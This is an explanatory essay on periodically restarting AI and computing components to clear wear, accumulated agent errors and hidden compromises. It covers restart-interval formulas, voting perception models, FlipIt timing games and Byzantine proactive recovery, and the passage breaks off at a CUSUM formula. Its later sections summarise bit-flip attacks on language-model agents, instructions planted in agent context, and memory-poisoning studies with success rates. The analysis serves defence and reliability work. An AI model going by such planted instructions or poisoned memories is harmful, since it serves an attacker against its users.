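A restart cannot repair physical wear. Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026), in *Machines that know they are aging*, describe how sustained voltage slowly reduces a processor's timing margin, the spare time it has to complete each operation. Memory errors caused by radiation become more frequent with heat and age, sensors drift, and batteries lose capacity. These processes could raise an AI system's risk of failure over time, but the article gives no failure rates for AI chips. The corroded resistors in the Titan supercomputer are stronger evidence that wear can matter, though they came from a defective part.

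Hardware wear can also go unnoticed. Chin and colleagues describe simulations of an autonomous marine vehicle whose software runs as if its hardware were still new. The vehicle performs well early in a long mission, then gets steadily worse as its battery and sensors decline, even though no single part fails. They also warn of the opposite mistake, switching to a cautious mode too soon and wasting the system's remaining capacity.

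### Long agent sessions

An AI agent can also get worse during a session because its context changes. The context is the text the model receives before each step, including its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. Early mistakes that stay in the context may lead to more mistakes.

Long tasks are hard even without this effect. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct errors, it has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. But a restart can help only if accuracy per step falls as the session goes on.

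Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that accuracy fell as the turns went on, even in a very simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best performer in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

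To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Very large models largely avoided this problem. But the models, including the very large ones, became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose.

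Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training that rewarded correct results may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern of errors. Removing old reasoning from the context may also have helped. For models that did not reason first, removing earlier turns reduced the problem, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve it.

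That result came from one family of reasoning models on an artificial task. Newer models still do worse late in realistic tasks, but the cause is less clear. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, data-analysis tasks averaging 33 requests each. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. Many late failures came from earlier wrong results that the agent carried forward. But later requests can also be harder, because they may require combining or restoring several earlier results, so a new agent might struggle with them too.

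Xu and colleagues also tested a restart. Partway through each task, they cleared the agent's code environment, including its stored variables and results, but kept the conversation. They then compared accuracy on the remaining requests with that of a run without a reset. The reset improved accuracy slightly where the run without one had scored below 70%, but reduced it substantially where that run had scored higher.

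Chance could produce part of this pattern. With or without a reset, a second attempt at the same requests will tend to go better after an unlucky run and worse after a lucky one. Comparing each reset run with several ordinary runs would help separate the effect of the reset from luck. Even if the pattern is real, an operator would have to know that a session was going badly before deciding to reset it.

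The evidence for clearing the context after a failed attempt is also weak. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models an agent that makes more errors per step when an earlier failure remains in its context. Clearing the context before trying again always helps in this model, because it includes no loss of useful information. Yang fits the model to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of problems at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. But Yang also cites an agent that started afresh each time and solved 49.5% of problems within five attempts, when independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. Some problems are too hard for a given agent, and this could explain the first gap as well.

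Changing how the agent receives an error may work better than clearing its whole history. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested how six models responded to failed tool calls. When the error appeared in its usual place in the conversation, five of them often failed to retry after a temporary fault or to correct a fixable call. When the software moved the error into a separate note, the same five almost always took the right next step, but the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, failed to stop when it should have. Exploratory checks on real sessions also suggested that removing history could lose useful context.

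In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), coding agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, even though the software summarised old conversation to save space. The researchers began resetting the session every hour. Five minutes before each reset, the agent received a message to update its notes, which were available in the next session. The researchers found that this helped, but report no measured comparison with other intervals. They expect the resets to become unnecessary as agents improve.

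*130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes the opposite approach, in which the researcher kept one coding session going for as long as possible to preserve the knowledge built up in it. The session file twice became too large to continue, and the researcher went back to a much smaller version from 18 December instead of starting afresh. This keeps some of the accumulated knowledge and removes the later build-up, much like restarting a calculation from a checkpoint.

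### Wear inside the component and change around it

Running time is also the wrong measure when the data a component receives have changed, as they do for the perception module when new kinds of vehicle fill the streets. The age of the training data matters instead, and only a change to the model, such as retraining, can help.

An operator can separate these causes by starting a fresh copy of the same version and giving both copies the same inputs. If the fresh copy does better on the same hardware, something has built up in the old one and a restart should help. If it does better only on another machine, the hardware is the more likely cause. If both copies do equally badly on both machines, the inputs have probably changed or become harder, and restarting will not help.

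## Restarting on a clock when faults are hidden

With a constant hazard, early restarts gain nothing if the operator notices every failure at once. But if faults can stay hidden, the chance that the component is already faulty grows with the time since its last restart, so regular restarts can be worthwhile because they end unnoticed faults.

Hidden faults happen in ordinary hardware. *PHOENIX* (2026) explains that cosmic radiation, shrinking transistors and low voltage can all flip bits in a computer's memory. The program may then crash, carry on correctly or silently corrupt its data, and users notice only the crash. Attackers also have a reason to prefer hidden faults, because a perception model that stops responding soon triggers an alarm, while one that responds on time but misreads road signs may not.

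### The best restart interval

Suppose compromises happen at a constant rate r, and a compromised component causes d more loss per second than a healthy one. The operator restarts the component every t seconds and cannot detect faults between restarts. Each restart causes a loss of c and always returns the component to health.

At s seconds after a restart, the component is compromised with probability 1 − e^(−rs). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time it spends compromised, so the cost per second is:

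C(t) = c/t + d [1 − (1 − e^(−rt)) / (rt)]

If t is short compared with the mean time to compromise, 1/r, there is a simpler version. A compromise happens in a given interval with probability of about rt. It is equally likely to come at any point, so on average it lasts for half the interval. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* uses the same step for failures that only a periodic inspection can reveal. The cost becomes:

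C(t) ≈ c/t + drt/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term, the cost of restarting, and increase the second, the loss from hidden faults. The sum is lowest where the two are equal:

t = √(2c / (dr))

*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) gives values for models that read traffic signs. A healthy model misreads 6.3% of signs and a compromised one 24.0%, so d, the difference, is 0.177. The mean time to compromise is 1,523 seconds. A restart takes 0.5 seconds, all counted as lost output. The formula gives an interval of about 93 seconds, and the exact version gives 95.

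| Restart interval (seconds) | Output lost to restarts | Output lost to hidden faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 30 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 93 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Never | 0% | 17.8% | 17.8% |

Being wrong by a factor of three in either direction costs less than one percentage point.

Whatever the interval, regular restarts can be worthwhile only if c is less than d/r. A restart gives, on average, 1/r seconds of healthy running, and each of those seconds saves d. In this example, d/r is 270 seconds of output, so a half-second restart is well below that limit, but a restart that took a person ten minutes of work might exceed it.

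This simplified calculation assumes that half a second without any output is no worse than half a second of misread signs. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres in that time. If half a second without output were ten times as harmful, the best interval between restarts would be about 290 seconds. A restart is much less harmful if another component still provides output while the model reloads, which is one reason to run several models at once.

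### Three models and a vote

Wen and colleagues studied a perception system with up to three models that do the same job. The approach comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Here the versions are different neural networks. A simple program, the voter, compares their outputs and passes on a result only under these rules:

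- With three models running, at least two must agree.
- With two running, both must agree. Otherwise the voter skips the output.
- With one running, the voter accepts whatever it produces.

Each model is healthy, compromised (still responding but making more errors) or non-functional (no longer responding). The system restarts a non-functional model as soon as it detects the failure, which is called a reactive restart. It can also restart one model at regular intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong. A restart reloads the model from a safe place in memory, which clears flipped bits and ends some attacks on the software around the model. It does not protect against images that an attacker has designed to fool a healthy network.

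To measure how often each model errs, the researchers trained three image classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet, on photographs of German traffic signs. The classifiers were 92% to 96% accurate on 12,630 test images. The researchers then created compromised versions by changing one randomly chosen weight in each network, which lowered accuracy to between 75% and 77%. They had selected random changes that produced similar drops, so the 24% error rate describes a fault chosen to be harmful, and many real bit flips do less damage.

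The researchers described the system's changes over time with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. Each token is a model, and the places are the three states. All models start out healthy. A healthy model becomes compromised after a random time averaging 1,523 seconds, and a compromised model becomes non-functional after another random time with the same average. A restart, which takes half a second on average, then makes it healthy again. A separate clock triggers a proactive restart of one randomly chosen model every 300 seconds, unless a non-functional model needs attention first. Solving the net gives the share of time the system spends in each combination of states. Reliability is the probability that the system does not give a wrong output. Multiplying the reliability of each combination by its share of time, and adding up the results, gives the overall reliability.

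| Models | Reactive restarts only | With proactive restarts every 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three | 0.903 | 0.953 |

The single-model row is easy to check. Without proactive restarts, a model spends equal time healthy and compromised, so its reliability is close to 0.848, the average of 0.937 when healthy and 0.760 when compromised. With restarts every 300 seconds, the simplified cost formula gives 0.919, almost the same as the Petri net's 0.920. With restarts every 93 seconds, it gives 0.926. Wen and colleagues varied the interval only between 100 and 900 seconds and found that shorter was better throughout that range, which agrees with the formula for a single model.

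They also found that lengthening the restart to three seconds made little difference. Raising the error rate of a compromised model from 10% to 60% reduced reliability by less than 4% with proactive restarts and by more than 10% without them. But if healthy models already made errors more than 20% of the time, restarts helped very little. In the cost formula, d is then close to zero because the restarted model is hardly better than the compromised one.

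### How much of the gain comes from voting

The three-model figures are less reliable. Voting helps only when models make different mistakes, and in these tests about 37% of one model's errors were also made by another. If α is this share and p is the error rate, the standard formula for the chance that at least two of three models err together is 3αp(1 − α) + α²p. Wen and colleagues quote this formula, but their function for three models in the same state multiplies the first term by an extra p, which makes joint errors look rarer than they are.

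| Healthy models | Compromised models | Published reliability | With the standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.947 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.927 | 0.799 |

In the published column, a system with three compromised models is more reliable than one with two healthy models and one compromised, which makes no sense. With the standard formula, reliability falls as the damage increases. Putting the formula's values into the same Petri net gives a reliability of about 0.86 without proactive restarts and 0.92 with them. Restarts are still clearly useful, but with these values three models are hardly better than one.

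Even this may overstate how well the three-model system does. The published 0.903 is the plain average of the four published values, which is the result if the three models together suffer one compromise every 1,523 seconds. If each model separately faced that rate, compromises would be up to three times as frequent. The three-model system would then reach only about 0.90 with proactive restarts, below the single model's 0.920, because each model would get only one restart in three.

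The two-model system has the highest reliability in the study because a skipped output counts as safe. Two healthy models both read a sign correctly about 90% of the time, which is less often than one model alone. They agree on a wrong answer about 2% of the time and disagree in the remaining 8%, when the voter gives no output. If both are compromised, they are both right only 61% of the time, yet the system's reliability is still 0.911. Wen and colleagues note that the result does not hold where skipping is unsafe, and that safety-critical systems usually limit the number of skips in a row. Skipping one frame of a traffic sign does little harm if the next frame shows it again, but if the models keep disagreeing about a stationary lorry, the car has to act without an output from the voter.

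The study also assumes that the voter and the restart mechanism never fail and that nobody can attack them. Wen and colleagues argue that both are simple enough to build in hardware or to run inside a small, mathematically verified operating-system core. This is plausible when the voter compares the names of traffic signs, but less plausible for object detection, where it must decide whether two slightly different boxes around a car refer to the same car. Every output goes through the voter, so a voter that is wrong 1% of the time cancels much of the gain from restarting.

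### Where the 1,523 seconds came from

The time to compromise is the weakest input. Wen and colleagues took it from *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), which instead estimates the average time between severe collisions for a car that relies on one undamaged academic laser-based detector. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector made three misses that could have caused a severe crash, lasting 17 frames in total. Oboril and colleagues combined this with data on how often drivers on German motorways are in situations where a miss would matter. They expected a real car, with several kinds of sensor, to do much better.

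The 1,523-second figure is therefore not evidence of how often radiation or attackers compromise a perception model. Wen and colleagues say such values are hard to estimate and depend heavily on the scenario.

The best restart interval grows with the square root of the average time between compromises, so a large error in estimating that time causes a smaller error in the interval. If compromises were a hundred times rarer, the best interval for the single model would be about 15 minutes instead of 93 seconds. If they happened once a year, it would be 3.7 hours. Most car journeys are shorter than that, so restarting the software whenever the driver starts the car would be enough.

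### The driving simulation

Wen and colleagues then tested the three-model system in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car used three sizes of the YOLOv5 object detector to find other vehicles. When the models did not agree, the car received no new perception output and kept its speed and steering. The simulation tests skipping more fairly than the reliability figures do, because a car that carries on unchanged can hit something.

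The car drove eight routes on four maps, covering each route five times with proactive restarts and five times without. Each run lasted about 30 seconds. In both conditions, the system restarted models that had stopped responding. The car collided in 33 of 40 runs without proactive restarts and in none of the 40 runs with a proactive restart every three seconds.

Chance cannot explain a difference that large, although 40 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 7%. But the conditions were extreme, with a mean time to compromise of eight seconds. Wen and colleagues derived that figure from the collision estimate of 0.4 hours and the 1.4 hours of recordings behind it. The same ratio applied to a 30-second run gives a little over eight seconds. The 1.4 hours are just the amount of data that Oboril and colleagues had, so with twice as much data and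 the same collision estimate, the method would have given about four seconds.

At this rate, a car without proactive restarts soon has two or three damaged detectors. In the simulation, such a car therefore often crashes, and frequent restarts can prevent this. The simulation does not estimate how many crashes restarts would prevent on real roads. In *Enhancing System Reliability via Multi-Version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation*, Wen leaves real-world implementation to future research.

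The simulation also made proactive restarts more effective by favouring compromised models with a probability of two-thirds. The Petri net picks a model at random, so if one of three is compromised, that model has a one-in-three chance of being restarted. A real system could favour compromised models only with some information about which ones they were, and using that information would make the restarts partly reactive. Random selection would have needed more restarts for the same effect.

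Wen and colleagues tested longer intervals on one of the eight routes, again with five runs per interval. The last row of the table shows the same route without proactive restarts.

| Restart interval | Runs with a collision | Average frame of first collision | Share of frames in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0 of 5 | None | 0% |
| 5 seconds | 1 of 5 | 526 | 1.3% |
| 7 seconds | 2 of 5 | 246 | 8.9% |
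| 9 seconds | 3 of 5 | 270 | 10.4% |
| No proactive restarts | 4 of 5 | 299 | 9.7% |

Collisions rose steadily as the interval lengthened, which suggests that shorter intervals were safer, but five runs are too few to tell neighbouring intervals apart. At seven and nine seconds, restarts had no clear benefit, and collisions began slightly earlier than without them. Wen and colleagues conclude that restarts delay the first collision, but they compare the average for this one route with the average for all eight. On this route alone, only the five-second interval shows a delay, and that figure is based on a single collision.

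Three seconds worked when models lasted eight seconds on average, but the right interval would be far longer if they lasted for weeks, so none of these intervals is a recommendation for a real car. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the study also leaves out computing power, energy use and the effect on speed. Running three detectors takes roughly three times the computing power of running one, and a car has a limited supply. The simulation did not test regular restarts on one model running alone, which would have shown whether the extra models were worth the added computing power.

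### How different the models need to be

Three sizes of YOLOv5 are similar networks, so they may well miss the same objects. Later research from the same laboratory suggests this matters. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared every pair and trio from seven detectors on CARLA images. Their main measure, coverage, is roughly the share of detections that at least one model gets right, which is the best result any voting rule could achieve.

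One recent YOLO model alone had a coverage of 0.81. Adding two other generations of YOLO raised it to 0.87, while adding two detectors of different designs raised it to 0.94. Similar models make the same mistakes, and a voter cannot recover an object that all of them missed.

High coverage doesn't guarantee a good result from voting, because voting can't identify which model is right. Nagao and Machida also measured mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections. The best single detector they scored, RetinaNet, reached 0.588, while the best of the 35 trios reached 0.571 by majority vote. A group of four that needed only two models to agree reached 0.609, but adding a weaker fifth model lowered the score to 0.559. Giving better models more weight might help. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*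 (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) applies that idea to traffic signs.

All of these models were healthy, and Nagao and Machida did not test restarts. Their results agree with the corrected reliability figures, in which three healthy models are only slightly better than one. The stronger reason to use several models is that the others can keep working while one is compromised or restarting.

### How many copies and in what order

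Three models are too few to handle a compromised model and a restart at the same time. In a talk on this research, Machida (2025) said that a three-model perception system can tolerate at most one compromised model. If another model is restarting while one is compromised, only the compromised model and one healthy model are left. When they disagree, the voter has to skip.

Engineers who protect other systems against intruders add copies for this reason. *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012) uses 2f + 1 + k copies of a control program, where f is the number of compromised copies that the healthy ones must outvote and k is the number that may restart at the same time. If f and k are both 1, the system needs four copies. A perception system would then need enough computing power to run a fourth detector.

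The order of restarts also matters, and improving it adds almost no overhead. The smart-grid design restarts the copy that has gone longest without a restart. Wen and colleagues' Petri net picks a model at random, so some models wait a long time. With three models and one restart every 300 seconds, the average time since a model's last restart is about 750 seconds under random choice and 450 seconds under strict rotation. Hidden faults therefore have less time to persist under rotation, though an attacker can predict the order more easily.

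### Checking the model instead

Some hidden faults, such as the changed weights in Wen and colleagues' experiments, are easy to find if the operator looks for them. The system already keeps a clean copy of each model to reload, so it could compare the running weights with that copy. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes a way to do this with checksums, which are short numbers computed from the weights. A checksum almost always changes when a weight does.

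Suppose each such check loses 0.02 seconds of output. The square-root formula applies again, with the loss from a check in place of the loss from a restart, and gives an interval of about 19 seconds between checks. Restarts would then be reactive, happening only when a check finds a fault. Including those restarts, the total loss would be about 0.25% of output, compared with 1.1% for restarting every 93 seconds without checking.

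The system could also use the votes to detect faults. A model that the other two keep outvoting is probably compromised, and the system could restart it immediately. In the simulation without proactive restarts, the system waited to restart a model until it stopped responding altogether. The result of 33 collisions against none therefore compares regular restarts with a weak form of detection. A comparison with restarts triggered by repeated disagreement would show how much scheduled restarts add.

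Regular restarts would probably still help a system that already checks for faults, because they can end faults the checks miss, provided that reloading the software removes them. If three models vote and two compromised ones make the same mistake, they outvote the healthy one, and the system would restart the wrong model. Checksums cover only the weights, so they miss an attack on the software that runs the network. *BitFlipScope* describes a detector that misses bit flips with little effect and relies on one fixed test input, which attackers could learn to get around.

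## Choosing a schedule against an attacker who adapts

The square-root formula for the restart interval assumes that compromises arrive at a constant rate, whatever schedule the operator chooses. That is reasonable for faults caused by cosmic radiation, but an attacker can react to the schedule. If a car restarts a perception model every 93 seconds, an attacker who knows this can strike one second after each restart and keep control for the other 92. If restarts are so frequent that attacks are no longer worth the effort, the attacker may give up. The rate of compromise therefore depends on the restart interval, so an operator can't rely on a rate measured under one schedule when choosing another.

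### The FlipIt game

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) introduced a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource, such as a server or a password. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, which lowers that player's score by a fixed amount. For a server, the defender might move by reinstalling the software and the attacker by breaking in. Players can't see each other's moves and learn who is in control only when they move themselves, so they sometimes lose points taking a resource they already hold.

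A player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moves per unit of time. Each player's cost is measured in that player's own time in control, so an attacker whose attack costs 10 minutes has to hold the resource for 10 minutes to break even. Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing* that an attacker who values control twice as much as another has half the cost for the same effort.

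Suppose both players move at regular intervals, and each starts at a random moment that the other doesn't know. The defender moves every t₀ minutes at a cost of k₀, and the attacker every t₁ minutes at a cost of k₁. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, an attack falls in any given interval between resets with probability t₀/t₁. As with random compromises, the attacker then holds the resource for half the interval on average. The benefits are:

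Defender: 1 − t₀/(2t₁) − k₀/t₀

Attacker: t₀/(2t₁) − k₁/t₁

If the attacker moves more often, the same reasoning with the roles exchanged gives:

Defender: t₁/(2t₀) − k₀/t₀

Attacker: 1 − t₁/(2t₀) − k₁/t₁

In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own interval. Suppose a reset costs less than an attack. The attacker's benefit is (t₀/2 − k₁)/t₁, so the attacker should attack more often if t₀ is above 2k₁ and stop if it is below. A moderate rate of attack makes sense only if t₀ = 2k₁. The defender's best interval is t₀ = √(2k₀t₁), the square-root formula again with one compromise every t₁ minutes. These two conditions give t₁ = 2k₁²/k₀.

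These values match the equilibrium that van Dijk and colleagues prove. If a reset costs less than an attack, the defender's benefit is 1 − k₀/k₁ and the attacker's is zero. If an attack costs less, the positions are reversed. If the costs are equal, each player has control half the time and spends as much as that control is worth.

For example, suppose each reset deducts 1 minute of control from the defender's benefit, and each attack deducts 10 minutes from the attacker's. The defender resets every 20 minutes and the attacker strikes every 200 minutes. The attacker has control 5% of the time, but its attacks deduct the same 5%, so its benefit is zero. The defender has control the other 95% of the time and its resets deduct 5%, for a benefit of 0.90.

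### Making attacks unprofitable

If the defender resets slightly more often than every 20 minutes, an attacker who attacks at a random moment holds the resource for less than 10 minutes on average, and so loses by attacking. Once the attacker stops attacking, the defender has control all the time and a benefit of just under 0.95.

Once the attacker is deterred, the defender has no reason to keep resetting, but if the resets stop, attacking becomes profitable again. Van Dijk and colleagues avoid this problem in a version of the game where the defender announces a rate first and the attacker responds. Deterrence is then the defender's best choice even if a reset costs up to about 1.9 times as much as an attack. In practice, this requires a schedule that the operator won't relax after a quiet year.

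*Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, by Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, analyses a related game without such a commitment. They find no equilibrium in which resets deter a lone attacker who targets the defender specifically. But if the defender also faces indiscriminate attacks that arrive at random, it can have reason to reset often enough to deter the targeted attacker.

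### When the attacker learns the last reset time

The 20-minute schedule works only if the attacker can't tell when the resets happen. An attacker with a stolen password can find out by trying it from time to time. In one version of FlipIt, the attacker learns on each move when the defender last moved. If the interval is fixed, the attacker can predict every future reset from one observation and strike immediately after each.

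The defender can instead draw each interval at random from an exponential distribution. The chance of a reset in the next minute is always the same, so knowing the time of the last reset doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. The table uses the results of van Dijk and colleagues with the same costs as before. In every row, the attacker knows the average interval.

| Resets | Attacker learns last reset? | Attacker's best response | Time defender has control | Defender's benefit |
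|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, just under 20 minutes | No | Give up | 100% | 0.95 |
| Fixed, 20 minutes | Yes | Strike after every reset | 0% | −0.05 |
| Random, 20 minutes on average | Yes | Strike every 34 minutes | 52% | 0.47 |
| Fixed, just under 10 minutes | Yes | Give up | 100% | 0.90 |
| Random, 10 minutes on average | Yes | Give up | 100% | 0.90 |

At 10 minutes between resets, random intervals are no better than fixed ones. But the defender loses less with random intervals if resets are too infrequent to deter the attacker, which can easily happen because the defender has to guess what an attack costs.

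A drawback of random intervals is that some are much longer than average, and an attack at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long one. On average, the attacker then holds the resource for one mean interval instead of half of one. Random intervals also double the average time that an accidental hidden fault, such as a rare bit flip, goes uncorrected. If the attacker can't learn when resets happen, fixed intervals with a random start are better than random intervals at the same average rate.

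A compromise is to wait a fixed time after each reset and then a random time before the next one. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, this raised the defender's benefit from 0.75 to 0.86 when an attack cost four times as much as a reset. The best fixed wait was slightly longer than the cost of an attack.

The defender can gather information too. *FlipIt* therefore recommends frequent monitoring, and *PoolFlip* (2025) adds a move that shows who controls a resource without resetting it. A checksum of a model's weights is a similar check, but it detects only changes to the weights.

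### Visible resets and slow attacks

An attacker who loses access may notice immediately. In the game that Laszka and colleagues study, the attacker sees every reset as it happens, but an attack takes a random time to succeed and fails if a reset interrupts it. The defender does best by resetting at fixed intervals. The attacker's best response to any such schedule is either to start a new attack immediately after every reset or never to attack.

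Laszka and colleagues note that this contradicts the lesson of FlipIt, that a defender should be unpredictable against an adaptive attacker. The difference comes from what the attacker can see. Random intervals help when the attacker has to guess whether a reset has happened. If every reset is visible, varying the intervals only makes some of them longer or shorter than the best length.

The defender also benefits when attacks take time. Suppose an attack takes 30 minutes on average and, as before, is worthwhile only if it gives the attacker more than 10 minutes of control on average. With a reset every 20 minutes, an attacker who starts immediately has control for an average of only 5.4 minutes per interval. Attacking becomes worthwhile only if the interval is longer than about 28 minutes, compared with 10 minutes if attacks succeeded instantly.

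### Resets that leave a foothold

Van Dijk and colleagues suggest extending FlipIt to resets that sometimes fail. If each reset works only half the time, an attacker who gets in at a random moment keeps control for an average of one and a half intervals, three times as long as when every reset works. To deter the attacker in the first example, the defender would have to reset every 6.7 minutes instead of every 20.

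A reset may also remove only part of an attacker's foothold. In *FlipLeakage*, Farhang and Grossklags model an attacker who takes over a system gradually, gains from leaked information, and keeps part of the foothold after each reset. Resetting cannot recall information that has already leaked. Suppose a takeover progresses steadily over eight hours and the defender waits longer than that between resets. A complete reset gives the defender the equivalent of four hours of full control before the attacker has everything again. If half the foothold survives, the reset gives only two hours. The defender should stop resetting if it takes too many resources or if the attacker recovers too quickly.

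FlipIt measures harm by how long the attacker is in control, so it is a poor guide when a moment of control is enough to do the damage. An attacker who wants to copy a secret key once may not mind losing access a minute later. *FlipLeakage* accounts for this by giving the attacker a one-off reward for a complete takeover.

### Proactive recovery of replicated servers

Engineers built systems that reset regularly to counter attackers long before language models existed. Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* describes a service that runs on several servers, called replicas, which all process the same requests in the same order. The service gives correct results as long as fewer than a third of the replicas are faulty, even if the faulty ones send false information or coordinate with each other. A service with four replicas can therefore tolerate one faulty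 replica.

Without recovery, this limit applies to the whole life of the system, and a patient attacker could exceed it by taking over replicas one at a time. Castro and Liskov's system therefore restarts each replica regularly, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. The limit then applies only to a "window of vulnerability", so an attacker has to compromise a third of the replicas within that window. The window was 2 to 10 minutes in normal conditions, and keeping it that short had little effect on response times.

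Each recovery has several steps:

1. A hardware timer interrupts the replica and starts a small recovery program stored in read-only memory. An attacker who controls the replica's software can't stop the timer or alter this program without physical access.
2. The program saves the replica's data and reboots it with code that it has checked against a stored fingerprint.
3. The replica replaces the keys it uses to authenticate messages, in case the attacker has copied them.
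4. The replica compares its data with the others' and fetches correct versions of anything damaged or missing.

Replicas take turns recovering, and each keeps its data and continues to process requests while it recovers, so restarting a healthy one doesn't push the system past the number of faulty replicas it can tolerate. An attacker can lengthen the window of vulnerability by flooding the network, but the replicas time each recovery and alert an administrator if it takes too long.

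Like the voting perception models, the replicas need to fail separately. Castro and Liskov suggest using different administrators, locations and software to make this more likely, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*. A later system, *BASE*, lets replicas run different existing programs for the same service. Castro and Liskov also suggest generating a slightly different version of the software at each recovery. Such changes don't stop a determined attacker for long, but with regular recovery they only have to delay the attacker until the next restart.

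### What a restart removes from an AI component

Reloading a model from a clean copy clears flipped bits, whether radiation or an attacker caused them. According to *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026), changing even a few bits can make a language model produce outputs an attacker wants. Operators may end an agent's session to clear accumulated errors, and doing so also removes any instructions an attacker has planted in its context.

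If the flaw is in the clean copy, however, every restart brings it back. Someone may have tampered with the training data, or the network may have a blind spot that specially designed images can exploit. In either case, the operator needs a different model. Stolen passwords also keep working after a restart until the operator changes them.

A restart also leaves open the vulnerability that let the attacker in. Finding it may have taken weeks, but using it again may take seconds, and the outcome in FlipIt depends on the cost of the next attack. Suppose a reset still costs 1 minute but a repeated attack costs only 0.1. In equilibrium, the defender still resets every 20 minutes, but the attacker now strikes every 2 minutes and has control 95% of the time. To deter this attacker, the defender would have to reset every 12 seconds, and each reset costs a minute. Restarting more often therefore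 won't work here, and the operator has to fix the vulnerability or change the component so that the old attack fails.

Diversity can make an attack harder in the same way. In *Threshold FlipThem*, the attacker has to control a minimum number of resources at once. For the perception system with three voting models, that number would be two. Taking over a second model takes little extra work if it shares a vulnerability with the first, but if the models differ, the attacker may have to develop a second attack before the next restart ends their control of the first model.

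Using different models helps less when the attack is in an agent's long-term memory, the notes that some agents store in one session and read in later ones. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the agent updates its memory after each session and retrieves from it before the next, so a single planted text can influence later sessions even if each one starts with a fresh copy of the model. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that the same planted content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memory. With poisoned memory and no defence, 55% to 67% of their responses shifted towards the attacker's target, so replacing one of these models with another would have left most of the problem in place.

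Castro and Liskov's replicas repair their data by comparing it with other replicas' data, but this is difficult for agents. The method requires every healthy replica to produce identical results from the same inputs, whereas two copies of an agent may write different notes about the same conversation. If both copies read the same poisoned web page, their notes may also agree on a false statement.

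An operator can instead restore a copy of the memory from before the poisoning, but if the attack was hidden, nobody knows when that was. An older copy is more likely to be clean, but restoring it discards more of what the agent has legitimately learned. Storing less involves a similar tradeoff. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that writing and retrieving memories freely improves agents' performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

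## Acting on a forecast of failure

A fixed schedule restarts every component at the same interval, whatever its condition. If a measurement such as memory use or response time tends to change before a failure, the operator may be able to replace only the components that are about to fail. The operator then has to decide whether the forecast is good enough to act on, and how likely a failure must be to justify a replacement.

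### Forecasts and detected faults

A forecast concerns a future failure, while a detector reports a fault that is already present. Salfner and Malek point out in *Reliability Modeling of Proactive Fault Handling* that a fault does not always lead to a failure, especially in a fault-tolerant system. Forecasting therefore means estimating whether the current situation will lead to a failure, early enough to act.

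Some monitors that give early warnings detect failures that have already begun. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor for robot arms that learns only from the part of a failed attempt after the "failure onset". The onset is when the arm drops the object for the last time or falls behind the pace of successful attempts, whichever is earlier. The alarm can come well before the attempt ends, but by then the arm has already gone wrong. For web-browsing agents, *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) places the onset at the first critical error that the agent fails to correct. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines detection with prediction for robots. One part of its monitor recognises a failure in the current camera image, and another predicts where the robot's next proposed movements will lead.

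Quickest change detection can either forecast a failure or detect a fault. It identifies when a stream of readings starts to behave differently, for example when a camera's distance estimates begin to drift away from the radar's. An alarm warns of a later failure if the drift is still within the specification. Once the drift exceeds the specification, the alarm reports an existing fault, and replacing the camera is reactive.

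A standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total W. Write f₀ for the distribution of readings from a healthy component and f₁ for the distribution after the change. Each new reading x updates the total:

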